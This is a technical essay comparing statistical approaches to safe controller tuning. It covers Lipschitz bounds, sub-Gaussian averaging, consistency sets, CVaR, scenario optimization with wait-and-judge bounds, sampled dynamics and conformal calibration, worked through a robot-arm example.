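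Gaussian noise has no largest error, so any $E$ is a guess about the tail. With a standard deviation of 1 mm and $E = 3$ mm, the chance that at least one of 30 readings is too high by more than $E$ is about 4%. Raising $E$ to 5 mm makes this chance negligible, but the first reading then certifies only 0.015 on either side instead of 0.025.

Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, keep the maximum slope but replace the maximum error with sub-Gaussian noise. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, estimates the margin at a gain by averaging the readings within a distance $\lambda$ of it. If $\kappa$ readings count equally in the average, the band extends on either side by

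$$L\lambda + \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\sqrt{\ln\frac{D\sqrt{1+\kappa}}{\delta}},$$

where $D$ is the number of gains on the grid and $\sigma$ limits the spread of the noise. The first term allows for the margin changing between neighbouring gains, and the second for the noise left in the average.

With $\sigma = 1$ mm, 100 gains and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise term is 0.62 cm for one reading and 0.32 cm for four. If the engineer averages only repeat runs at gain 0.30, so that $\lambda$ can be tiny, four readings with a mean of 0.8 cm give a lower limit of about 0.48 cm. With LoSBO, one reading gave nearly the same limit, but only under the assumption that the error is at most 3 mm. In this example, the engineer needs three extra runs to avoid that assumption, and a single extreme reading makes up only a quarter of the average.

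In a simulated robot-arm task, CoLSafe's region was larger than SafeOpt's after the first experiment, and it had stopped growing by the 60th. The comparison depends on the settings chosen for each method, so it doesn't establish that averaging generally explores faster.

### Keeping every system that fits the data

LoSBO in effect considers every curve that obeys the slope limit and passes within $E$ of the readings, and it certifies a gain only if all of these curves are safe there. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, apply the same principle to regions over states. The engineer knows which states are allowed, and knows that the true dynamics belong to some set $U_0$ of possible systems. After observing $k$ trajectories, the engineer keeps the consistency set $U_k$, which contains the systems in $U_0$ that would have produced exactly those trajectories.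 A starting state is safe for $T$ steps if every system in $U_k$ keeps the state within the allowed set $X$ throughout:

$$S_k^T = \{x : f^{(i)}(x) \in X \ \text{ for all } i = 0, \dots, T \text{ and all } f \in U_k\}.$$

Here $f^{(i)}(x)$ is the state that system $f$ reaches from $x$ after $i$ steps.

Suppose a machine has one state that obeys $x_{t+1} = a x_t$, where $a$ is between −4 and 4, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Before the engineer collects any data, only starting states between −0.25 and 0.25 are known to be safe for one step. The engineer starts the machine at 0.25 and sees the state move to 0.5. Only $a = 2$ fits this measurement, so every starting state between −0.5 and 0.5 is now known to be safe for one step.

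The number of trajectories needed to identify a linear system with $n$ states depends on the horizon $T$. With a horizon of one step, $n$ trajectories are enough whenever safe learning is possible at all, because each shows how the system acts on one direction in the state space and $n$ independent directions determine the whole matrix. With two steps, $n/2$ trajectories (rounded up) are generically enough, meaning for all but special systems such as one whose state never moves. Each trajectory then shows how the system acts on both the initial state and the next one. With no limit on the length, one trajectory is generically enough, because its first $n$ steps can supply all the directions. Later steps add no information. A typical system with four states therefore needs four, two or one trajectories, depending on the horizon.

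The decrease from four to one does not make learning safer, because a longer trajectory must start from a state that stays safe for longer. In the one-state example, no start except zero is safe forever, since $a$ might be 4. The unlimited horizon is useful only if the engineer already knows that none of the possible systems diverges. Even for a known linear system, deciding whether a given start is safe forever is computationally intractable in general, so Ahmadi and colleagues compute a smaller region that they can guarantee is safe.

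The one-step algorithm also either finds the true system or proves that no sequence of safe experiments could do so. When a SafeOpt run stalls, by contrast, the engineer can't tell whether the machine or the band is the cause. The one-step algorithm uses each observation to choose the next starting point, which can make learning possible when it otherwise wouldn't be. In one two-state example, (1, 1) is the only safe starting point at first, and repeating it would never identify the system. But observing it once rules out enough systems to make (2, 1) safe, and a trajectory from there identifies the true system.

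These counts require exact measurements. If each measurement has a bounded error, the one-step safe region can still be computed exactly, but an observation may leave more than one possible system. As with LoSBO, the guarantee is deterministic and depends on the initial assumption, here that the true system lies in $U_0$. If it doesn't, the region may be unsafe from the start.

### Estimating only the mean and covariance

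A maximum error is a poor description of wind gusts or rough ground, where larger disturbances are always possible but increasingly rare. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning of Uncertain Environments*, consider a machine with known dynamics and a random disturbance $w$ that shifts the state at each step. They estimate the covariance of the disturbance while the machine runs. At each step, a safety filter changes the proposed command as little as possible so that the next state is safe for every $w$ that satisfies

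$$w^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} w \leq \frac{tn}{(t-n-1)\,\delta}.$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance estimated from $t$ past disturbances, $n$ is the number of state variables, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the next state is unsafe. With one state variable, the left side is the square of the disturbance after dividing it by its estimated standard deviation.

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. The inequality holds for any distribution, but the mean of the left side equals $tn/(t-n-1)$ only for Gaussian noise. The theorem therefore still needs the Gaussian assumption, although it uses an estimated covariance instead of a known one.

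Farokhi and colleagues also derive a tighter limit from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance of the left side as well as its mean. They give a version for non-Gaussian noise too. The table gives the largest disturbance, in standard deviations, the filter must allow for with one state and $\delta = 0.01$. The non-Gaussian row assumes that the estimated variance is correct.

| Method | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
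|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, known standard deviation | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Gaussian noise, estimated standard deviation, exact | 3.17 | 2.63 |
| Chebyshev version | 4.79 | 3.96 |
| Markov version | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Non-Gaussian version | 41.8 | 26.3 |

Most of the 11.2 limit comes from the looseness of Markov's inequality, and very little from not knowing the covariance. More data cannot bring the limit below 10. With one state and zero-mean Gaussian noise, the exact limit after ten steps is only 3.17, calculated from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. An engineer who trusts the Gaussian assumption should use the exact calculation.

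The non-Gaussian version replaces the Gaussian assumption with a known limit $\zeta$ on the average fourth power of the disturbance's size, which restricts how heavy the tails can be. The filter then adds $\sqrt{2\zeta/(t\delta)}$ to the estimated variance in every direction and allows for a squared error of up to $2n/\delta$ relative to this larger variance. The table uses $\zeta = 3$, the value for a Gaussian with a variance of 1. Heavier tails need a larger $\zeta$, and for some distributions, such as Student's t with four or fewer degrees of freedom, no finite value exists. If the mean of the disturbance is also unknown, the amount added to the variance no longer shrinks to zero as the machine runs.

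Another extension lets the mean and covariance depend on the state, as when a robot drives from tarmac onto gravel. It divides the state space into regions, treats both as constant within each, and estimates them from the data collected there. The noise within each region is again Gaussian. The engineer must supply limits on how much the mean and covariance vary within a region, and the formulas divide these limits by $\delta$. For example, with one state, a constant mean and $\delta = 0.01$, if the variance can deviate by 5% within a region, the filter adds five times the variance to its estimate. The regions therefore have to be very small, which makes collecting enough data in each one slow.

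The paper's only test is a simulated robot that steers around ten obstacles under Gaussian noise. Farokhi and colleagues show one trajectory, which they describe as typical. They set $\delta = 0.3$, which allows a 30% chance of an unsafe state at each step, and that would be unacceptable on most real machines. They did not test the non-Gaussian or state-dependent versions.

### The cost of an unknown tail

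A method that assumes nothing about the error distribution beyond its mean and standard deviation needs very wide margins, even when both are known exactly. Suppose the engineer wants to know how far a reading can be too high, except with some small probability $\varepsilon$. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, gives a bound of $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the mean error, and no smaller number works for every distribution.

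| What the engineer knows about the error | Margin for ε = 0.05 | Margin for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.64 | 3.09 |
| Student's t with ten degrees of freedom | 1.62 | 3.71 |
| Only its mean and variance | 4.36 | 31.6 |

At a failure chance of 0.001, moderately heavy tails require a margin 20% larger than the Gaussian one, but knowing nothing about the distribution's shape makes the margin ten times larger. For the arm, with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a reading would have to exceed 32 mm before the engineer could certify anything from it.

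The distribution that requires 31.6 gives the same tiny negative error in 999 cases out of 1,000 and an error 31.6 standard deviations above the mean in the remaining case. A sensor that occasionally returns garbage might behave somewhat like this, but ordinary friction and vibration do not. Such a distribution also undermines the assumption that the variance is known, because an engineer who took 100 readings at one gain would have about a 90% chance of seeing no large error and therefore estimating the standard deviation as zero. A method that relies only on the variance thus protects against rare large errors only if the engineer has learned of them in some other way.

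### Between one distribution and all of them

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, limits how bad the worst cases are on average. Ordinary value-at-risk at the 1% level is the loss that only 1% of cases exceed, so it is the same whether those cases miss the limit by a millimetre or by 10 cm. CVaR is the average loss over that worst 1%. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) gives the standard formula,

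$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(s) = \inf_z \ \mathbb{E}\left[z + \frac{\max(s - z,\, 0)}{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $s$ is the amount by which the machine exceeds its safety limit, negative when it is safe, and $\alpha = 0.99$ selects the worst 1%. If the engineer simulates 1,000 runs of the arm, requiring $\text{CVaR} \leq 0$ means that the ten worst runs must be safe on average. A few may still fail, but the constraint is stricter than allowing ten failures of any size.

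Computing CVaR, an average over the worst outcomes, still requires choosing a distribution. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a finite set of sampled noise values to steer a simulated robot among 20 obstacles that do not avoid it. A CVaR computed from these samples cannot include an error larger than the largest sample. If only the mean and variance are known, the worst-case CVaR equals Cantelli's margin, which is 31.6 standard deviations at the 0.1% level.

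A distributionally robust constraint lies between the two, because it must hold for every distribution in a chosen set, called the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) combines CVaR with a Wasserstein ball, which contains all distributions within a given distance of the recorded data. In the simplest version, the distance is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Even a small radius can have a large effect when the constraint concerns rare events. Moving the worst 1% of the arm's errors by 1 cm moves the whole distribution by only 0.1 mm on average, so a radius of 0.1 mm already adds 1 cm to the CVaR at the 1% level. The paper's method therefore learns the shape of the ball from the controller's performance, so the ball can be wider in some directions than in others.

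*Data-driven Safe Control of Linear Systems Under Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties* (2022) designs safe controllers directly from data for linear systems with unknown dynamics. It considers zero-mean noise that is Gaussian with a known covariance, Gaussian with an uncertain covariance, or non-Gaussian with an unknown distribution. The designs use value-at-risk, a distributionally robust version of it, and CVaR. Separating these cases is sensible because an engineer who doubts only the covariance can keep the Gaussian assumption.

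### Who knows the bounds?

All these methods replace a distribution with numbers that the engineer may not know either. Baumann and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant can be approximated from data. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects this where no violation is acceptable, because the estimate requires experiments that must already be safe. This objection is strong for the arm, because a slope estimated at the low gains tried first may be far too small for the gains at which the arm begins to oscillate.

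The usual argument for fixed bounds is that an engineer can at least interpret a maximum slope (the Lipschitz constant) and a maximum error. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and accept that practitioners must judge each case separately. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025), Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues agree that such assumptions usually cannot be proven, and ask only that a domain expert be able to judge whether they are realistic. They extended LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own slope and noise limits, and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, running one lap of a track per experiment. The car never left the track or violated another constraint. In simulation, the method performed about as well as the multi-constraint version of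 SafeOpt.

The reply is convincing partly because a cautious bound on the slope does less harm than a cautious bound on the RKHS norm. Doubling the norm bound prevented two thirds of SafeOpt's runs from starting. If the engineer doubles $L$ to 40, the first reading still certifies 0.0125 on either side, and LoSBO reaches gain 0.45 after twelve runs instead of six. With several parameters the loss is greater, because the certified volume shrinks in every direction. A cautious bound on the noise does more harm, because the first reading certifies nothing once $E$ exceeds 0.8 cm.

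But a single $L$ has to cover the steepest part of the curve. If the margin can drop by 200 cm per unit of gain once the arm starts to oscillate, each reading of 0.8 certifies gains only within 0.0025 on either side, and reaching gain 0.45 takes 60 runs, more than most hardware budgets allow. A Gaussian process with a long length scale would reach 0.45 in far fewer runs because it assumes that no such drop exists. Which method is better depends on how sure the engineer is of that assumption.

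Limits on moments are harder to justify than fixed bounds. An engineer can often find a sensor's maximum error in its data sheet, but few know the average fourth power of a disturbance. That average depends mostly on rare, large disturbances, which a short record is unlikely to contain.

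## The case for sampling an explicit model of the noise and the unknown function

An engineer who cannot name the largest possible reading error, or the average fourth power of the errors, may still be able to write a program that produces realistic errors. The sampling approach needs only such a program. A theorem then limits the chance that a new case from the program falls outside a band wide enough to cover all the earlier simulated ones. The theorem still holds if the program includes heavy tails, a spread that grows with the gain, or a margin that suddenly collapses. However, it covers only what the program produces, so it applies to the arm only if the program resembles the arm.

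### How many draws are enough

Suppose the engineer simulates $m$ reading errors and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on the next error. The bound is too small if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all errors exceed it. This happens only if none of the $m$ draws came from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, 66 draws are enough to bring this probability below $\delta$, whatever the distribution of the errors.

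Control theorists call this the scenario approach, and each draw is a scenario. The same idea works when the bound consists of several numbers, as long as the engineer finds them by solving a convex optimization problem (roughly, one without misleading local optima). If there are $d$ such numbers, or decision variables, the condition is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{m}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{m-i} \leq \delta.$$

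The left side is the probability that fewer than $d$ of the $m$ draws fall in a set of probability $\varepsilon$. With $d = 1$ it reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^m$.

Campi and Garatti proved this condition in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* and showed that no smaller number of draws works for every convex problem. In one of their examples, they draw 1,650 points in a plane from an unknown distribution and fit the narrowest strip that contains them all. The strip has three decision variables, two for its centre line and one for its width. The condition gives 99.999% confidence that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. An earlier bound gives a confidence of −47.4 for the same strip, which is uninformative.

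Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold requires about ten times as many draws. With ten decision variables and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the engineer needs 285 draws for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2,942 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 29,513 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Reducing $\delta$ adds far fewer draws, because the number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. In the example with a single error bound, reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ raises the number from 66 to 132. No engineer could run the arm 30,000 times, but a computer can simulate that many errors in a moment.

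### From simulated errors to a band

In their 2025 method for sampling the noise, Tokmak and colleagues keep the Gaussian process regression and the RKHS norm bound $B$, and replace only the assumption about the noise. After each experiment, the method simulates errors and uses the largest as a bound $\bar e_i$ on the error in that reading. To make these bounds reliable over an unlimited number of iterations, it divides $\delta$ among them, giving iteration $t$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$. For one function, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the method needs 71 draws at the first iteration and 171 at the 200th. Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowed chance that an error exceeds its bound, and this 10% applies to each error separately, not to the whole run.

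The bounds then enter the multiplier $\beta$:

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_n}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\bar e_1^2 + \dots + \bar e_n^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance the engineer enters into the regression, and $\lambda_n$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K_n(K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$, which is always below 1. The first term is the same as in the sub-Gaussian formula. The second term replaces the logarithm and determinant with the combined size of the simulated bounds.

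For the arm, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 mm, the largest of 71 simulated errors is typically about 2.6 mm. After one run, this gives $\beta = B + 2.6$, whereas the sub-Gaussian formula gives $B + 4.3$ at the same $\delta$. The simulated bound is smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker, since each error may exceed its bound with a probability of 10%.

The advantage disappears as readings accumulate. After 30 runs at the same gain, the sampled version's noise term is about 15, compared with 4.7 in the sub-Gaussian formula. The sub-Gaussian formula accounts for independent errors partly cancelling, but the sampled version allows every error to reach its bound and push the estimate in the same direction. Each new band at that gain therefore still extends at least about 2.6 mm on either side of its centre, however often the engineer repeats the run. Repeat runs narrowed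 the band when CoLSafe averaged them, but they hardly narrow it here.

Tokmak and colleagues also prove that the algorithm comes close to the best reachable setting in a finite number of iterations, provided that $\beta$ grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations. They do not prove that $\beta$ satisfies this condition, and they note that it would fail under some noise models.

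### One noise level for every gain

Being able to simulate the noise separately at each gain matters because a single error bound for all gains can be wrong at every one of them. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm at gain 0.30 and 1 cm at gain 0.9, and that the engineer pools equal numbers of errors from both. Then 10% of the pooled errors exceed 1.28 cm. At gain 0.30, this bound is 13 standard deviations, so errors almost never exceed it, and a reading of 0.8 cm is too small to certify safety, although the bound for that gain alone would be 0.16 cm. At gain 0.9, errors exceed the pooled bound in 20% of runs rather than the average of 10%, and the correct bound would be 1.64 cm.

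The method of Tokmak and colleagues avoids this by drawing errors from the noise model for the gain the engineer has just tested. The noise model therefore only has to be right at tested gains, where the engineer can check it with repeat runs. A model of the margin also has to be right at untested gains, which is much harder to check.

But the method combines the bounds into one $\beta$ for all gains, so a noisy reading at one gain widens the band everywhere. If the engineer runs the arm once at 0.30 and once at 0.9, $\beta$ rises from $B + 2.6$ to about $B + 26$. SafeOpt intersects each band with the earlier ones, which preserves what the first run established, but further runs at low gains then add very little. Entering each reading's own noise variance into the regression, instead of one $\sigma^2$ for all, would remedy this. The noise term after these two runs would then be about 3.7.

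Tokmak and colleagues tested the standard method with input-dependent noise, and it made unsafe choices. They had given it a noise scale far too small for the actual errors, which at input $a$ were $|a|/5$ times a draw from Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. In a companion test with uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, they gave it a suitable noise scale, and it performed about as well as their own method. A more useful test with input-dependent noise would have given the standard method the noise scale at the noisiest input.

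The heavy tails probably mattered less than the wrong scale. Suppose the engineer simulates 71 Gaussian errors and gets the typical bound of 2.6 standard deviations. If the real errors follow a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same scale, about 3% of them exceed the bound, well within the permitted 10%. If they are Gaussian with twice the simulated standard deviation, about 20% exceed it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the spread of the noise therefore matters more than the shape of its tails. The shape becomes more important when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller.

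The same study tuned two controller parameters for a simulated Franka Emika robot arm, which had to reach a target position quickly and with little effort. The search began from a single safe setting and ran for 200 iterations without an unsafe experiment, even though the best-performing settings lay where the safety margin was small. In this run, $\beta$ stayed within the growth limit that the proof needs. The result supports the algorithm as a whole but is weak evidence about how it handles unusual noise, because the assumed noise was Gaussian with a constant spread. The researchers set the RKHS norm to 1 in all their experiments, which was correct by construction for the artificial functions but an assumption for the robot.

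### Drawing whole curves

The norm bound $B$ is the hardest number to justify in this method, and the 2026 method of Tokmak and colleagues removes it by simulating the unknown function too. It describes the margin as a sum

$$g(a) = \sum_{r=1}^{N} c_r\, \varphi_r(a),$$

in which the engineer chooses the basis functions $\varphi_r$ and a probability distribution for the coefficients $c_r$. To produce one scenario, the method draws a set of coefficients, which gives a curve. It also draws an error for every reading so far and subtracts it from the reading, which gives a possible true margin at each tested gain. Then it changes the coefficients as little as possible, in the sense of least squares, so that the curve passes through those margins. After many scenarios, the highest and lowest curve values at each gain form the band.

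With Gaussian coefficients, the curve is a Gaussian process, but the engineer can choose other distributions. Heavy-tailed coefficients allow an occasional very large bump. Step-shaped basis functions allow jumps, which Tokmak and colleagues demonstrate with Haar wavelets, a standard family of step functions, and coefficients from a Student's t distribution. In that example, the band covered the true function after one reading and after fifteen.

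The engineer can just as easily express a prior that varies with the input, by adding a slope to the average curve and using narrower bumps and more widely spread coefficients at high gains. The theorem holds for any program that generates independent curves, not just one that sums basis functions.

Suppose the engineer believes that the margin stays well above zero up to some gain, where the arm starts to oscillate and the margin collapses at once, and that every collapse point between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely. The only unknown is then the collapse point, so 66 draws are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The region extends to the lowest collapse point among them, which is about 0.507 on average. The engineer gets all the gains up to 0.5 without any experiments, whereas with a Gaussian process that has the same smoothness everywhere, the engineer had to add them run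 by run.

Beyond a gain of 0.5, however, the region grows very slowly. A successful run at the edge of the region rules out only the collapse points below it, and the next set of draws moves the edge by about 0.007. Reaching a gain of 0.9 would take more than 100 successful runs, each with a small risk, and under the engineer's prior the arm would probably collapse on the way. No statistical method can avoid this if readings below the collapse point give no warning of it.

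### Counting the curves that matter

A band over a grid has two decision variables for each input, an upper and a lower limit, so the binomial condition can require a very large number of curves. In the main example of the 2026 study, the grid has 1,000 inputs and therefore 2,000 decision variables. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the condition requires 21,338 curves. When the researchers drew that many, only 41 touched the edge of the band. The condition allows for a different curve setting each of the 2,000 limits, but one curve usually sets the limit over a stretch of neighbouring inputs.

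The 41 curves are the support scenarios, those whose removal would change the band. The average chance that a new draw falls outside the band is roughly the number of support scenarios divided by the number of draws. Here that is about 0.2%, far below the 10% the engineer asked for, so the band is much wider than necessary.

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, had already found a way to use this information. The engineer first solves the problem, then counts the support scenarios and computes $\varepsilon$ from the count. If there are $k$ of them among $m$ draws, $\varepsilon = 1 - t$, where $t$ is the one solution between 0 and 1 of

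$$\frac{\delta}{m+1}\sum_{j=k}^{m}\binom{j}{k}t^{\,j-k} = \binom{m}{k}t^{\,m-k}.$$

Putting $k$ into the binomial condition in place of $d$ would be a mistake, because that condition assumes the engineer knows before drawing that there can never be more than $d$ support scenarios. A count made afterwards is random, and Campi and Garatti show that treating it as fixed in advance gives a false guarantee. Accounting for this randomness raises $\varepsilon$ only slightly, though. They fitted the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a problem with 101 decision variables, and found 28 support scenarios. At a confidence shortfall of one in a million, the binomial condition with 101 variables gives $\varepsilon = 15.17\%$, and wait-and-judge gives 6.71%. If the engineer had known in advance that there would always be 28 support scenarios, $\varepsilon$ would have been 5.97%.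 The true probability of a point falling outside the sphere was 3.67%, and in 500 repetitions it never exceeded the wait-and-judge value.

The disadvantage is that the engineer can't know beforehand how many draws to make. According to *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), a guarantee issued before sampling needs some prior information about the number of support scenarios, such as the upper bound given by the number of decision variables in a convex problem. Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a guess at the number of support scenarios, draws enough curves for that guess, and counts the actual support scenarios. If the resulting $\varepsilon$ is too large, it starts again with the new count and fresh curves. It also divides $\delta$ among the attempts so that repeating the process doesn't weaken the guarantee.

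| Rule | Curves in the final band | Curves drawn in all | Support scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial condition | 21,338 | 21,338 | 41 |
| Wait-and-judge | 674 | 1,877 | 28 |

The wait-and-judge band was also narrower over most of the inputs, because fewer curves span a smaller range. By the same rough estimate as before, a new draw falls outside it about 4% of the time, which is closer to the 10% allowed.

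The 2016 version of wait-and-judge also requires that the support scenarios alone give the same solution as the full set. Ties can break this condition. For example, if a program draws the same curve twice from a short list, removing one copy leaves the band unchanged, so neither copy counts as a support scenario, even though the band depends on having one of them. *Improved Compression Bounds for Scenario Decision Making* (2025) describes a later wait-and-judge bound that needs no additional assumptions about the problem or the algorithm.

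This reduction in computation made it possible to use the method on hardware. Tokmak and colleagues tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, using a grid of 10,201 settings and three unknown functions, one for performance and two for safety. The binomial condition would have required more than 600,000 draws of all three functions at every iteration. With wait-and-judge, an ordinary laptop could handle the computation. The pendulum completed 20 experiments without a safety violation, which is again too few to confirm a 90% guarantee. It swayed much less with the final controller than with the initial one.

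The pendulum experiment also tested only part of the method. The researchers used Gaussian coefficients and a standard kernel for the basis functions, so the prior was in effect a Gaussian process, though they assumed uniform noise. Heavy-tailed coefficients and jumps appeared only in the simulated example with Haar wavelets, which involved no tuning.

### The real function as one more draw

The guarantee depends on the arm's true margin curve being one more independent draw from the program that produced the scenarios. If it is, the true curve is no more likely to leave the band than any other new draw. If the program makes only smooth curves and the arm has a collapse point, even a million draws will not include one that collapses. More draws reduce sampling error but do not correct a wrong model. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

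Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, describe a use of the same theorems that avoids this problem because the scenarios are real observations instead of simulated ones. The engineer can still use doubtful prior knowledge to choose a design. The design may then perform poorly, but the estimate of its risk remains correct. They call this the separation principle. A manufacturer that had measured the margin curves of several hundred arms could build a band from them, and the guarantee would hold for the next arm off the same production line whatever the engineers believed about its dynamics. An engineer with a single arm has no such collection and has to generate the scenarios from the model, so errors in the model carry over to the guarantee.

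The step that fits the curves to the readings has another problem. If the true curve is a draw from the engineer's prior, its distribution given the readings is the Bayesian posterior. The method of Tokmak and colleagues generally produces a different distribution, as they acknowledge, and they treat it as a modelling assumption in its own right. But an engineer who believes the prior and the noise model usually cannot also believe the fitted distribution, because the prior and noise model together imply the posterior instead.

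The difference can matter for safety. Suppose the margin at gain 0.9 has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1 cm, reading errors also have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the first reading there is 2.5 cm. Such a high reading probably contains a positive error. Bayesian updating accounts for this and gives a mean margin of 1.25 cm with a standard deviation of 0.71 cm, so the chance that the gain is unsafe is about 4%. The fitting step makes each curve pass through 2.5 cm minus a simulated error, which gives a mean of 2.5 cm, a standard deviation of 1 cm and an apparent chance of only 0.6%.

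When the readings are accurate compared with the prior, as at gain 0.30, the two calculations nearly agree. The fitting step inverts a matrix. In the Gaussian case, if all coefficients have the same variance, adding the ratio of the noise variance to the coefficient variance to each diagonal entry makes this step an exact Bayesian update. Tokmak and colleagues mention adding a constant to the diagonal, but only for numerical stability. There is no similarly simple correction for heavy-tailed coefficients, so the engineer would need a slower sampling method to draw from the true posterior.

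### Sampled dynamics without a random truth

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, also draw whole functions, in their case from a Gaussian process posterior over how a machine moves from one state to the next. They require at least one draw to lie within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the true function at every input, but they do not require any draw to equal the true function or the draws to surround it. If each draw has probability at least $p$ of being that close, the chance that all $N$ draws miss is at most $(1-p)^N$. With bounded measurement errors, the engineer needs enough draws to make this bound at most $\delta$.

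The difficulty is finding $p$ when the truth is unknown. Prajapat and colleagues derive

$$p = e^{-(C + \phi(\tau))},$$

where $e^{-\phi(\tau)}$ is the probability that a draw from a zero-mean prior stays within $\tau$ of zero everywhere. The constant $C$ accounts for the distance between the true function and the posterior mean, and computing it requires a bound on the RKHS norm. The method therefore swaps the assumption of a random truth for the number that function sampling was meant to avoid.

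A controller can plan one sequence of commands that is safe for all the draws. The plan leaves a margin around each predicted path for the tolerance and for disturbances, which must have a known maximum. As the machine runs, the controller discards draws whose predictions are too far off, and the proof shows that this never removes the draw close to the truth.

The main benefit is that each draw keeps the same dynamics for the whole plan. An earlier method computed the uncertainty step by step and let the model's error take its worst value at every step, as if the car's steering could err left at one moment and right at the next. In a simulated lane change, that method's predicted region became too large to be useful within 14 steps, while the sampled version covered all 51 steps of the manoeuvre. The researchers tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws. More draws allowed a smaller tolerance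 and so a tighter region, though the improvement eventually levelled off.

In a second simulation, of a pendulum, 70 draws were enough for 99.9% confidence because 36 earlier readings had narrowed down the pendulum's dynamics. For 70 to be enough, each draw must have had at least a 9% chance of being close enough. The controller stayed within its limits, but each planning step took about 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, while the simulated pendulum needed a new command every 15 milliseconds. Both simulations also had almost no noise.

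*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error. The method draws the dynamics once, from the prior, and trims the draws as data arrive. For a system with one state, the required number of draws contains the factor $e^{B^2/2}$, where $B$ is the norm bound. This factor is about 2 for a bound of 1.3, but it exceeds $10^{21}$ for a bound of 10, the norm of the artificial functions in the SafeOpt tests. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer draws were enough in practice. An engineer who uses fewer draws than the theory requires gives up the proof, much as one who sets $\beta = 2$ does.

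Their experiments nevertheless support checking every draw instead of only the average prediction. When swinging up a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart, a controller that was safe under the mean dynamics violated the limit during training, while one that was safe under every draw did not. On a real remote-controlled race car, the version that checked every model also had lower collision costs than the one that used the mean. The race car experiment used a set of neural networks instead of Gaussian process draws, so the theorem did not apply. The limit in all these experiments was on the expected cost of an episode, which permits occasional collisions if the average stays low enough.

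## The case for calibration without a distribution model

Simulated errors are only as realistic as the program that produces them. Calibration avoids this weakness by using errors from recorded runs. The engineer predicts the outcomes of past runs, measures the prediction errors, and makes the region conservative enough to allow for nearly all of them. The calculation requires no kernel, norm bound, maximum slope or noise distribution, only the assumption that new data resemble the old.

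### The 990th smallest error

The usual technique is split conformal prediction. Suppose that a factory has records of 3,000 runs of one type of robot arm, each at a gain drawn at random from the range that customers use. The engineer wants a lower limit on the margin that the next run will show, and accepts a violation probability of ε = 0.01. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside 999 randomly chosen runs as the calibration set, and fit a model of the margin, $\hat g(a)$, to the other 2,001.
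2. For each calibration run, subtract the measured margin from the predicted one. The error is positive if the prediction was too high.
3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(999+1)\times(1-0.01) = 990$. Call it $q$.
4. For the next run, at gain $a$, use $\hat g(a) - q$ as the lower limit.

The new run's error and the 999 recorded errors are exchangeable, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. The lower limit fails only if the new error is larger than the 990th smallest recorded error. That would put it in one of the top ten places, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance of happening.

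This argument uses only the order of the errors, so the shape of their distribution doesn't matter. The nine largest could each be a metre larger and $q$ would stay the same. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 mm, $q$ is about 2.3 mm, the same value an engineer who knew the distribution would have used. Cantelli's inequality, which also works for any distribution, would give about 10 mm. However, $q$ doesn't indicate how large the remaining 1% of errors are.

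The model doesn't have to be accurate either. If $\hat g$ predicted a margin of 2 cm at every gain, many errors would be large, so $q$ would be large and the engineer would certify little or nothing. A bad model therefore makes the limit too low to be useful, but the limit is still valid, so the engineer can use a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse.

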